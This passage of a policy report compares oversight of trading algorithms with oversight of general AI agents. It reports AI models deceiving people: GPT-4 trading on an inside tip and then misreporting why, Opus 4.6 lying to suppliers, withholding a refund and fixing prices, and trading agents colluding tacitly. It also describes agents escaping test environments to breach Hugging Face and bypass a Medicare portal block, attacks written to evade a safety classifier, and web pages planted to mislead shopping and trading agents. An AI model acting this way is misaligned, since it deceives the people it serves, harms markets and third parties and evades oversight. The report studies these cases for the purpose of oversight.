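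Failures are also an unrepresentative sample. Regulators write long reports about errors that got through, but nobody publishes reports about oversized orders that a limit rejected. Without a count of those rejections, it is unclear whether New York's basket limit prevented any disasters after 2013, and the published record probably makes automatic limits look less useful than they are.

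## What experiments with trading and shopkeeping agents show

An experimenter can run the same simulated market a thousand times and count the uneventful runs as well as the crashes, which is impossible with a real market. Researchers have done this with trading programs that learn and with language models that trade. These systems pursue profit and can do little except place orders, so the experiments test whether a single measurable objective makes a system easy to oversee. Other researchers have kept profit as the goal but allowed a wider range of actions, by giving a language model a shop to run.

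### Two traders that learn to hold back

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which a few informed traders know what an asset is worth before its price reflects this. Other traders buy and sell at random, a group of investors responds to the price but not to news, and a market maker sets the price. The same informed traders trade a new asset each period, so they interact repeatedly.

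Suppose an asset that is usually worth $10 is worth $13 today, and every 100 shares that the informed traders buy push the price up by $1. If two of them buy 100 shares each, the price rises to $12 and each makes $100. Neither can do better by changing only its own order. If both buy 75 instead, the price rises only to $11.50 and each makes $112.50. But then one of them could buy 112 and make about $127, leaving the other with about $85. This temptation to cheat usually breaks up arrangements to buy less.

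The informed traders in the simulation were Q-learning programs. Each kept a table scoring every order size in every situation, with each situation defined by the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. After each trade, the program changed that order's score in that situation to 99% of the old score plus 1% of a new estimate. The estimate was the profit just earned plus 95% of the best score available in the next situation. The program usually placed the order with the highest score but sometimes tried one at random, less often over time.

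Each experiment had 1,000 sessions, and each session ran until no program had changed its strategy for a million periods. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not communicate. They still learned to compete less aggressively, and how they did so depended on the market.

When random trading was light and many investors ignored the news, the last price was a fairly good sign of whether the other program had held back. The programs traded cautiously until the price moved too far, then both traded aggressively for a period or two. To test this, the researchers forced one program to place a larger order. That program made extra money in that period, but in the next one both programs traded aggressively and earned less than usual. The threat of this punishment kept profits about 10% above the competitive level. When the researchers removed the last price from the programs' tables,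 the extra profit disappeared.

When random trading was heavy, the programs held back because both had learned to underrate large orders. A program that places a large buy order loses heavily if the random traders buy at the same moment, because they push up the price it pays. It then gives that order a very low score and rarely tries it again, so the score stays low even though the loss was bad luck. A lucky gain has no such lasting effect, because the program repeats the order and the score soon falls to what the order is really worth. Both programs therefore stop placing large orders, and each earns more because the other has stopped too. When the researchers forced one of these programs to trade aggressively, the other did not react.

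Other investors pay for the extra profit. In the example, the price stops at $11.50 instead of $12 when the asset is worth $13, so outsiders learn less from it about the true value. In the simulations, greater collusion went with less accurate prices and lower liquidity (it was harder to trade without moving the price). Colliard's *AI trading algorithms can make markets less competitive* describes a related failure in which trading algorithms stop exploring too soon and settle on prices that cost investors more.

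A firm running one of these programs would see a healthy profit and have no reason to look further. The broker's size limit would not help, because the harm comes from orders that are too small, and surveillance for manipulation would find no false orders. As in the multitask model, the score leaves out something that matters, in this case the interest of the wider market. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), a speech by a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warns that the gap between the score and that interest may widen when a system is trained on returns.

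The profit figure doesn't show which mechanism is at work either. In two of the simulations, each program earned about 54 units per period, through punishment in one and the learning bias in the other. Dou and colleagues warn that limiting the programs' memory might prevent punishment but could make the learning bias worse.

These are simple programs in an invented market, and the paper calls itself a proof of concept. Some sessions needed billions of periods to reach stable behavior, which would be impractical in real trading, although firms train programs in simulated markets before using them. Later simulations used programs that could plan further ahead. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) reports Dou's finding that such programs can learn to create price bubbles and profit from them when enough other investors chase rising prices.

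### Testing whether anyone enforces the bargain

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to calling any of this collusion. Collusion is a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper's abstract rules out agreement, communication and intent. The objection is strongest for the learning bias, where no program threatens another. It is weaker for the programs that punish, because each program's strategy makes cheating unprofitable for the other.

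Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, developed a way to tell these cases apart. They copy a running market, force one trader in the copy to cheat for one period, and compare how its rival behaves in the two markets. Both markets use the same random numbers, so almost any difference between them comes from the cheating. If the rival does not respond to the cheating, no one is enforcing the cartel.

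In Tran and Yu's main trading market, Q-learning programs moved 86% of the way from competition to a full cartel. But when one program cheated, its rival never reacted, and the cheating was profitable. Tran and Yu attribute this to the same learning bias. Their result is consistent with that of Dou and colleagues, who found punishment only where many investors ignored the news, and Tran and Yu's market has no such investors.

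The researchers also trained small language models to set prices in a market with two sellers. Models trained against a rival that copied their last price learned to keep prices high but never retaliated. Some models trained against a rival that undercut them learned to match price cuts. Each model then played against a copy of itself. Successful pairs of both types earned nearly the full cartel profit, but only those that matched cuts could enforce the high prices. This happened in four of nine training runs, and even then small cuts were profitable.

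A competition authority would want to treat these pairs differently. Introducing one seller that undercuts might break up the unenforced arrangement, but the other pair would match the cut. Profit is exact and immediately available here, but the authority could not use it to tell which pair it was dealing with.

### Language models in markets

Most language models without special training for these markets used less sophisticated strategies. Tran and Yu gave 13 of them a plain description of a market and told them to maximise profit. Of the nine tested on pricing, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival, and its prices reached cartel levels in two of eight sessions. Many of the others followed a rule of thumb that ignored market conditions. On an index where 0 means competition and 1 means a cartel, Qwen3-8B scored −5.10 in a market with little random trading and 1.37 in one with a lot, because it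 did not adjust its orders to the market. GPT-5.5 scored close to 0 in both markets.

Most of the models that wrote about price wars in their notes never started one, so the notes were not a reliable guide to the models' behavior. This supports Brunnermeier's doubts about relying on an agent's own explanations.

Different systems may have trouble colluding with each other. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two copies of a DeepSeek model reached stable collusion on prices after an average of 195 rounds, but stable collusion did not emerge when the model was paired with a Q-learning program. Many firms using the same model could be a problem even if none of them collude. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that a market can work well with naive traders if their errors are independent, but agents built on the same model may all make the same error.

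*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared Q-learning programs with language models, using withdrawals from a mutual fund rather than trading. Each investor chose whether to take its money out or leave it in. A wave of withdrawals can force a fund to sell assets at low prices, so it can be rational to withdraw because others are withdrawing. The Q-learning investors coordinated well, but they all withdrew even when the economy was strong and they had no reason to. The language models did not withdraw in those conditions, although differences in their beliefs made the overall outcome harder to predict.

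Both kinds of investor had the same financial aim and the same two possible actions, so an objective that anyone can measure and a very narrow action space did not alone determine whether there would be a run on the fund. How the system had learned to decide also mattered, which gives some support to Brunnermeier's case for adding understanding to the list of features.

In *Project Logos* (2026), the BIS Innovation Hub is working with the Bank of England and the German Bundesbank to compare language-model portfolio managers with rule-based ones in a simulated market. They want to find out what makes the managers' decisions more similar or less similar. The project was still under way at its last update in June 2026, which reported no results.

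### Breaking a rule to make a profit

A trading agent can also raise its profit by breaking the law. *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes an experiment by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception. The researchers told GPT-4 that it was a trader at a struggling firm whose manager needed better results. A colleague then gave it a tip about a merger that was not yet public. The model had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, but it bought the shares in about three-quarters of runs. When it reported the trade to the manager, it nearly always gave a different reason.

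The firm's profit would have made this look like a good decision. The researchers caught it because they could read a private scratchpad where the model had written its real reasons. They had designed the scenario to put the model under pressure, so the result shows that GPT-4 could behave this way, but not how often it would at an ordinary firm.

GPT-4 is now several generations old. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) used a wider set of tests for secret rule-breaking and found that OpenAI's o3 model acted covertly in about 13% of cases. Training o3 to reason about a rule against deception cut this rate to 0.4%. However, the trained model was also more likely to notice that it was being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

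Other tests with 2025 models let the agents talk to each other. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found more collusion among sellers that could exchange messages than among sellers that could not. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a forum post, reports the share of auction games in which each model appeared to seriously break competition law: 75% for Grok 4, 51% for o3, 36% for Claude Opus 4 and 23% for GPT-4o. These numbers are shaky because the game logs were judged by an AI model, o3, which was also one of the models tested.

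### A shop in an office

In spring 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs, an AI testing company, set up the experiment and did the physical work. The model could search the web, email suppliers, take notes, talk to customers on Slack and change prices. Its instructions were to make a profit and not go bankrupt.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the net worth of a shop run by an AI model fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. The steepest drop came when the model bought metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. The falling balance showed that something was wrong, as profit and loss would at a trading firm.

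But the balance was a poor guide to what had gone wrong. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost about $15 online, the model said it would keep the request in mind. The missed profit of about $85 would not appear in the shop's accounts. For a while the model also told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It gave a discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all its customers. Around 1 April it claimed that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that it had no body, it tried to email Anthropic's security staff. This cost the shop almost nothing, but it would have alarmed the owner of a real one.

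Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025. It had replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, provided better tools for tracking costs, and added another AI agent as chief executive. The shop now mostly made a profit. Anthropic thought one of the most useful changes was making the shopkeeper follow procedures, such as looking up a product's cost and delivery time before quoting a price. The chief executive was less useful because it approved most requests to treat customers leniently.

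Some of the remaining mistakes had nothing to do with the balance. An employee suggested a contract to buy a large quantity of onions later at a price fixed in advance. Both agents supported the idea until somebody told them about a 1958 US law that bans trading in onion futures. The shopkeeper also offered a person a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A trading program cannot make either mistake because it cannot draft contracts or offer jobs. The model got better at making money, but the profit figure did not show these mistakes.

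Higher profit can be a sign of worse behaviour. Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and operates a vending machine business for a year. The model's instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported in *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* that Claude Opus 4.6 had achieved the highest average balance so far, about $8,000. During the simulation, it promised a customer a refund but decided not to send it, and it lied to suppliers to get lower prices. In a version with competing machines, it persuaded its rivals to fix prices.

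An owner who compared models by their balance would have chosen this one. The result calls for caution, because the instructions invited ruthless behaviour and some of the model's notes suggested that it knew it was in a simulation, so it may have treated the lies as moves in a game. But businesses also tell their agents to maximise profit, and nobody knows how reliably a model can tell a real customer from a simulated one.

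### Agents that buy for other people

A shop's owner can at least check its balance. When an agent buys something for a user, the user wants good value, which a bank statement doesn't record. Suppose she would pay up to $30 for a meal, and her agent accepts the first offer, at $25, when another restaurant would have charged $18 for the same food. Her statement won't show that she could have saved $7.

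Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft studied this in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where 100 customer agents shopped for restaurant meals or home improvements among 300 business agents. The researchers set in advance what each purchase was worth to each customer, so they could calculate the value a customer received minus the price. The agents ran on models including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and some smaller open models.

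The customer agents strongly favoured whichever business answered first. Replying quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality. Giving customers more options often made the results worse, because most agents still contacted only a few businesses. Some businesses were also allowed to cheat, for example with false awards or hidden instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted these attacks, while GPT-4o and some of the open models could be tricked into sending all their payments to those businesses.

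Misdirected payments would eventually show up in somebody's accounts, but the preference for fast replies would not, because every customer would get an acceptable meal at a price she had agreed to. The researchers could see the loss only because they had written down what each customer wanted. In real use, someone would have to compare a sample of purchases with the offers the agent passed over, which is slow but possible if the agent keeps records of both.

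### An experiment on the features themselves

None of these experiments changes one of the five features while holding the other four constant, and no published experiment seems to. The traders and the shopkeeper differ in their models, tasks and opponents as well as their action spaces. Even the two phases of Project Vend are hard to compare, because Anthropic changed the model, tools and procedures together, and the first phase was a single run of one shop.

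A better experiment could start with a simulated company whose agent can only place and cancel orders from a fixed catalogue. All its actions pass through one gateway, its gains and losses appear immediately, payments become final after a day, and an operator answers for any harm. A second version could let the agent also write emails and sign contracts, but still route them through the gateway so that only the range of actions changes. Other versions would each remove a different feature. Settlement needs two versions, one that delays the measurement of losses and one that changes when payments become final, because these affect oversight differently.

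Each version would run both with and without a person approving every action, to measure how much harm dropping the review adds. Suppose dropping it raises the number of harmful outcomes per 100 runs from 2 to 3 with the narrow action space, and from 4 to 12 with the broad one. That would be good evidence that the narrow action space is part of what makes review unnecessary. If harm rose by the same amount in both versions, the action space would not explain why review is unnecessary.

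The researchers would plant problems, such as a false invoice, a misprinted price or a customer who proposes an illegal contract, and count how many each control missed. Judges who did not know the agent's profit would score the harm.

The main difficulty is the number of runs needed. Reliably telling a failure rate of 2% from one of 1% takes about 2,300 runs in each group. Testing seven versions, each with and without review, would therefore take roughly 32,000 runs, and comparing the effects of review across versions would take more. Tran and Yu's method of copying a simulation and changing one thing could reduce this number, but it works best with models that researchers run themselves. With those models, copies gave the same answer in 94–98% of calls, compared with 23–45% for models accessed through OpenAI's service.

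Software can simulate every feature except the liable licensed firm, because a simulated firm has nothing to lose. Researchers could instead hire people to set the agent's limits, and dock the pay of only some of them when the agent does harm. This would test whether people set better limits when their own money is at stake, though losing a day's pay is a much milder penalty than losing a licence. The reviewers would have to be human too, since the experiment also has to measure careless approval.

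## What is known about oversight of AI agents in use

Until August 2026, Claude Code, the coding agent that wrote the Calgary hydrologist's trading platform, asked users by default to approve each action in advance. Users could turn this off. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used the agent for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among those with 750 sessions.

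Experienced users still paid attention to the agent. They interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users, where a turn runs from the user's instruction until the agent stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving actions to watching the work and stepping in when necessary, which is roughly the change that trading firms made.

The figures fit that account, but only some interruptions are oversight. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32% of interruptions). In another 17%, the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Users who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they may have trusted it more from the start.

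The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so the typical user is probably still at the keyboard when the agent finishes. But the longest turns are getting longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic's own staff also went from stepping in 5.4 times a session in August to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate is a good sign for the quality of the work, but a task can succeed and still cause harm that nobody has counted.

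### Which actions people can undo

Claude Code is one product, used mostly by programmers. To see a wider range of agents, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from companies that build their own agents on its models. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message. Anthropic had Claude classify the calls, because its privacy rules prevent staff from reading them.

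A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, though not necessarily by approving the action. Involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, where an agent has more chances to make mistakes. A person can easily check a one-line code change, but few people would approve every step of writing a compiler.

Only 0.8% of the calls in the sample, or about 8,000, looked irreversible. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions a day would take four irreversible ones.

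The rate also depends on what people currently use agents for. Software engineering accounts for nearly half the calls, and programmers keep old versions of their files, so they can usually restore what an agent has changed. Coding jobs also weigh heavily in the sample because a job with 300 file edits counts 300 times, while a job that sends one contract counts once. An agent that handles a company's correspondence would presumably have a much higher rate.

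Claude also judged each call without seeing the rest of the job. When an agent opens a confidential file, it changes nothing that would need to be reversed, but if it later quotes the file in a message, the company cannot undo the disclosure.

Completed trades are also irreversible in that the buyer can't withdraw, but she can usually sell the shares a minute later for nearly what she paid. Traders rarely need to undo an action because they can cheaply offset it, which depends on a narrow range of possible actions and a liquid market. A company that has emailed a customer the wrong price list can apologise, but it has no equivalent way to offset the email.

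### An automatic reviewer

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic started to replace the approval prompts with "auto mode", which new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans now use unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. In late October the company said it would do the same in most of its other Claude apps. In auto mode, a separate AI classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. This rule is rather like a circuit breaker, since it calls in a person when something unusual happens.

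Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues that permission prompts had stopped working as review. Users approved 97% of them, which alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably harmless. But a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off entirely, and about half of command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt.

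Users paid more attention when the agent showed them a plan for the whole job, and they rejected 39% of these plans. A plan shows what the agent is trying to do, while an approval prompt might show one line of code with no context. People at trading firms likewise approve a strategy and let software place the orders.

The best evidence against permission prompts is an experiment by Anthropic, which hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. In each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

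The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer whose own files were at risk. Anthropic also designed the study and sells the product, and it wants users to leave its agents running for longer. The result probably exaggerates how bad people are at overseeing agents. The decline during a session is harder to discount, because the stakes were equally low at the beginning and the end. It resembles the behavior of the Citigroup trader who dismissed a long list of warnings with one button.

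Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, using an AI model to grade the harm in each. Of the sessions in which people approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

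The classifier may well be a better reviewer than a tired person, but it still has to judge what a command will do and whether the user would want it. In the experiment, it let through 116 dangerous commands. A broker's size limit would have rejected the same oversized order 1,053 times. Apollo Research, which had earlier caught GPT-4 trading on inside information, separately wrote attacks designed to get past the classifier. The classifier missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Its miss rate should be lower in ordinary use, where commands aren't designed to get past it.

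Anthropic has added some prohibitions that a user can't override within auto mode, such as those on sending passwords or private code to an outside address. These are closer to a hard block, except that the classifier must first detect that a file contains a password. For high-stakes changes to the systems that run a live business, Anthropic still recommends that a person review the agent's actions.

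Approval, whether by a person or a machine, is only part of oversight. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) distinguish three practices for overseeing agents: auditing the work afterwards, monitoring it in real time, and steering. Trading has close equivalents of the first two in its surveillance reports and alerts, but steering is less familiar there. A programmer who sees Claude Code heading in the wrong direction can redirect it by explaining what she meant. Staff at a trading firm can stop a simple program or change its settings, but they can't explain to it what they meant. People who supervise general agents therefore have one advantage, provided they are watching while the agent works.

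### What developers disclose

Anthropic's figures cover only agents built on its own models, and they omit any review that happens in a customer's own systems after Claude has finished. Anthropic also cannot reliably tell which of a customer's tool calls belong to the same job. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what developers across the industry had made public about 30 widely used agents by the end of 2025.

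The Index has eight entries on safety for each agent, or 240 in all. The researchers found no public information for 135 of them. Here are some of the entries that correspond most closely to controls on trading:

| What the researchers looked for | Agents, out of 30 |
| --- | --- |
| A documented way for the user to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Autonomous operation with no documented way to stop it | 4 |
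| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a usage limit | 12 |
| Documented isolation from the rest of the computer or network | 9 |
| Documented safety testing by an outside party | 3 |
| A stable identity that websites can verify | 7 |

On some business platforms, an operator cannot stop one agent without stopping all of them. European regulators said a trading firm should know which program sent each order, so that it would not have to stop every program to stop one.

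The gaps are largest for business platforms, where 66% of the safety entries are empty, compared with 44% for chat assistants. These platforms let a company set up an agent that starts work automatically, for example when a new email arrives, so nobody may be watching when it acts. But agents on these platforms tend to have a narrower range of actions. HubSpot's agents, for example, work mainly inside the customer's own databases and tools, which limits the damage they can do to outsiders.

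The researchers worked from public documents and did not test the agents, so an empty entry may mean only that the developer keeps its safeguards private. They invited the companies to correct the entries, but only four gave substantive comments.

For most of these agents, outsiders can tell whether a control exists only from what the developer chooses to publish. Trading firms don't publish their risk limits either, but a regulator can ask to see them and punish a firm that has none. Publishing a long list of safeguards would not by itself make agents safer.

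Agents are also hard to inspect because responsibility for them is divided. When a business builds an agent on HubSpot's platform, OpenAI supplies and controls the model, which the business cannot examine. HubSpot controls the software around the model, but the business decides what the agent is for, and HubSpot cannot foresee every use.

Almost all of the 30 agents depend on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The model supplier is therefore a possible point of control, because an agent has to call the model before it can decide on its next step. But Anthropic has had trouble linking tool calls, which suggests that a supplier sees only fragments of an agent's work, much as a broker sees only its own customers' orders.

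Website owners know even less about the agents that visit their sites. Six of the 30 agents identify themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser and connect from the kind of IP address a household would have. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent attaches a cryptographic signature that lets a website confirm where a request came from. If an agent damages a website, the owner may therefore be unable to tell whose agent it was.

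### How long it took to trace four incidents

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, discovered that an AI agent had broken into its systems. It stopped the attack two days later. On 16 July it announced the break-in and said it had reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said its own models had broken in during an internal test of their hacking ability.

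OpenAI had learned of its role in the attack only the day before, and partly by luck. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask about the attack, apparently unaware that it was the source. On 19 July, OpenAI staff found that models had broken out of their test environment and began cancelling the passwords and access keys involved, some of which belonged to Hugging Face. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face the next day for help cancelling these, Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same event.

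It was one of four such cases that came to light between July and September. In another, an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, to look up figures on medicine spending for an internal test. When the portal blocked its access to some information, the agent found a way around the block. According to the news agency Anadolu, Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had got into the systems of three companies in May.

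| Incident | Agents acted | Developer knew | Developer disclosed it | Time from first action to disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | 10 days |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | August | 10 September, to the Australian government | 84 days |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
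| Three companies (Google) | May | By September | September | 3 to 5 months |

The delay was shortest for the one attack that the victim noticed and announced. Because the delays varied so much, the public heard about the incidents in a misleading order. The Ukrainian news report *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (bzh.life) describes Google's case as the first in which an AI model escaped a controlled test and entered real systems, although Anthropic's breaches had begun in April.

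By comparison, US brokers and exchanges must report each day's orders to the Consolidated Audit Trail by the next trading day. The difference is in record-keeping more than in how quickly authorities act. Regulators took nearly five months to explain the Flash Crash, and prosecutors took almost five years to charge Navinder Sarao over it. But today's audit trail keeps a record of every share order outside the firm that sent it, before anyone suspects a problem. The records of the Medicare incident stayed with OpenAI, and the Australian government could not have asked for them because it did not know there was anything to ask about.

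OpenAI found the Medicare incident in August, during a review it began after the Hugging Face attack. Without that attack, it might have found the incident much later or not at all. OpenAI knew of the incident by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which bases its timeline on documents tabled in Australia. The company emailed the government about four weeks later. It told ITPro (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*) that it had spent that time "validating and investigating the facts".

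OpenAI sent the email to a public mailbox for reporting security flaws, and officials saw it the following day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and how the notification was made. OpenAI and the Australian government seem to have had nothing like the emergency contact procedures that European rules require trading firms to test.

Parts of the Hugging Face story were still unclear after OpenAI came forward. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how Hugging Face revised its account several times, including a correction on 30 July about the involvement of other parties. The identity of one of these parties, which had set up some of the testing software outside OpenAI, was still unknown.

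OpenAI also asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what its agents had done. They published 91 pages, but OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack but ends a week before OpenAI worked out that its models were responsible, so the review does not cover the delay in tracing the attack. By contrast, the FCA itself chose the period for its Citigroup investigation, which went back to 2013.

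People could only partly undo these incidents. Hugging Face cancelled the stolen passwords, and OpenAI shut down the unreleased model that had taken part. But the agents had already obtained the test answers they were after, and nobody can reverse the reading of a file the way an exchange can cancel a trade. In the Medicare case, the agent saw aggregate statistics and the names of some internal files, but OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister calling the impact "relatively minor", which seems fair. No control at OpenAI had stopped the agent, and the damage was small because the portal happened to hold little sensitive information.

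All four incidents took place in tests, and in the Hugging Face case OpenAI had switched off safeguards that customers' agents normally have. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often agents in ordinary use break into systems, and they include only those that somebody found.

These incidents do provide some evidence about tracing, because the conditions were about as favourable as they are likely to be. The agents belonged to large, identifiable companies that kept logs, employed security staff and were willing to admit what had happened. OpenAI could search its records for the missing passwords, and it had a reputation to protect.

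None of this is necessarily true of an openly released model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. The developer then has no record of what the agent does and cannot switch it off. Investigators might still trace the person running it through an internet address or a bill for rented computing power, as in other kinds of computer crime. But if the agent that broke into Hugging Face had run on an open model, there might have been no company to come forward on 21 July. Open models also help defenders, and Hugging Face used one from China to help end the attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

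### Agents with brokerage accounts

General agents have also entered share trading, where the chokepoint and the licensed broker are already in place. On 27 May 2026, Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents to its trading platform and announced a credit card for agents (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood launches agentic trading, announces credit card for AI agents*). The agents come from other companies, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* (2026). Customers have opened more than 150,000 agent trading accounts. Robinhood says it does not control, supervise or audit the agents.

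Suppose a customer puts $2,000 into an agent account and tells her agent to find promising small companies. The agent reads the news, picks one and sends an order for 1,000 shares at $2 each. The order then goes through the same checks as anybody else's. If the agent can only buy shares with money already in the account, the most she can lose is $2,000.

The earlier part of the process has changed a great deal. At a trading firm, one company writes the program, tests it, sets its limits, monitors it and bears the loss if it fails. Here, an AI company trains the model, the customer writes the instruction and supplies the money, and Robinhood carries out the order. FINRA requires people who design trading algorithms for brokers to register, but a customer who types "find promising small companies" has in a sense designed a strategy without having to register or test anything. She has a reason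 to be careful because she bears the loss, but she may not know how.

No single party sees the whole transaction either. Robinhood receives an order without the reasoning behind it, while the model's supplier may be able to see the reasoning but not what happened to the order. In one group of tool calls that Anthropic studied, agents traded cryptocurrency for profit, but the company could not tell whether the trades were real. Claude gave this group an average of 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy, one of the highest scores, and only 2.2 for risk.

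This division matters most if somebody deceives the agent. A fraudster who owns a large block of shares in a tiny company could publish a web page of false good news, written to appeal to AI agents. If the customer's agent reads the page and buys, her order passes every check because it is affordable, of ordinary size and close to the market price. If 5,000 agents each spend $2,000 this way, the fraudster can sell them up to $10 million of shares.

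Fraudsters have long done this to human investors, who differ in what they read and how gullible they are. Agents built on the same few models may be fooled by the same page within minutes of one another. A sudden price jump could trigger a trading pause, and Robinhood could notice thousands of its customers buying an obscure share at once. Investigators could later use the audit trail to find the fraudster's sales, but they would trace the purchases to 5,000 customers, none of whom had decided to buy that share.

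The sums are still small relative to the whole market. If each of the 150,000 accounts held $1,000, the total would be $150 million, less than 4% of the $4.1 billion that one fund set out to sell on the day of the Flash Crash. The share price of a very small company is much easier to move than the market as a whole.

On 23 June, Foster and Sherman (2026), two Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee, and several colleagues wrote to SEC chairman Paul Atkins about AI agents that trade for retail customers. They asked what protections investors have, and whether existing securities law is enough or Congress needs to act. They also asked what legal responsibilities brokers, AI developers and "AI agents themselves" have, according to *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026), from Rep. Bill Foster's office.

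Brokers under the market access rule must run its checks whoever or whatever chose the trade, and Robinhood's statement about not supervising agents cannot release them from that duty. But the rule covers only the order, so it does not settle whether Robinhood should find out anything about an agent before connecting it, such as whether anyone has tested it.

The rule covers even less of what AI developers do, because a company that only supplies the model holds no customer money and sends no orders. The agents themselves own nothing a court could take and hold no licence a regulator could withdraw. If the agent spends the customer's $2,000 on worthless shares, she could try to recover it from the fraudster, if anyone finds him, or argue that Robinhood or the AI company should have protected her. Otherwise she bears the loss, because she authorised the agent, even though she never saw the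 order.

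## Attempts to give general AI agents the features trading has

Regulators and exchanges built much of the oversight of trading only after failures, including the checks brokers must make, the combined record of orders, and the pauses in trading a single stock that apply across exchanges. Lawmakers could presumably build similar oversight for AI agents. The differences between agents and trading programs would then show what work remains.

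This is the best reply to the objection that agents lack the features of trading, but oversight of trading developed slowly. In *The Hare-Tortoise Race in Law & Technology*, Azzutti compares when financial rules and new trading technology appeared. He finds that the rules consistently came later, and he thinks the gap is now at its widest, about a decade after the EU's last major reform.

Regulators could also build on the exchanges' membership rules. Since long before computers, only members could trade on a stock exchange, so orders already passed through brokers and the SEC could require the brokers to check them. Trading programs had never been able to write letters or sign leases, so no law had to stop them. General agents work in email, web shops and company files, where nobody has to go through a member firm to act.

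Overseeing general AI agents doesn't require a single measurable objective, since almost none of the trading controls use one. Companies and governments have made some attempt to provide each of the other four features.

### Payment networks and model suppliers

An agent that spends money has to use somebody's payment system, so payments are the easiest place to build a chokepoint. In September 2025 Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, a set of shared technical rules for purchases by agents. It relies on "mandates", instructions that the customer signs with a cryptographic key so that any change to them can be detected.

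Suppose a customer asks her agent to buy running shoes. If she is there to approve the purchase, she signs the exact basket, including the price and the shop. If she won't be there, she signs a description in advance, such as one pair in her size for under $120. The shop and the payment company can check her signature and, if she later disputes the charge, compare the purchase with what she signed.

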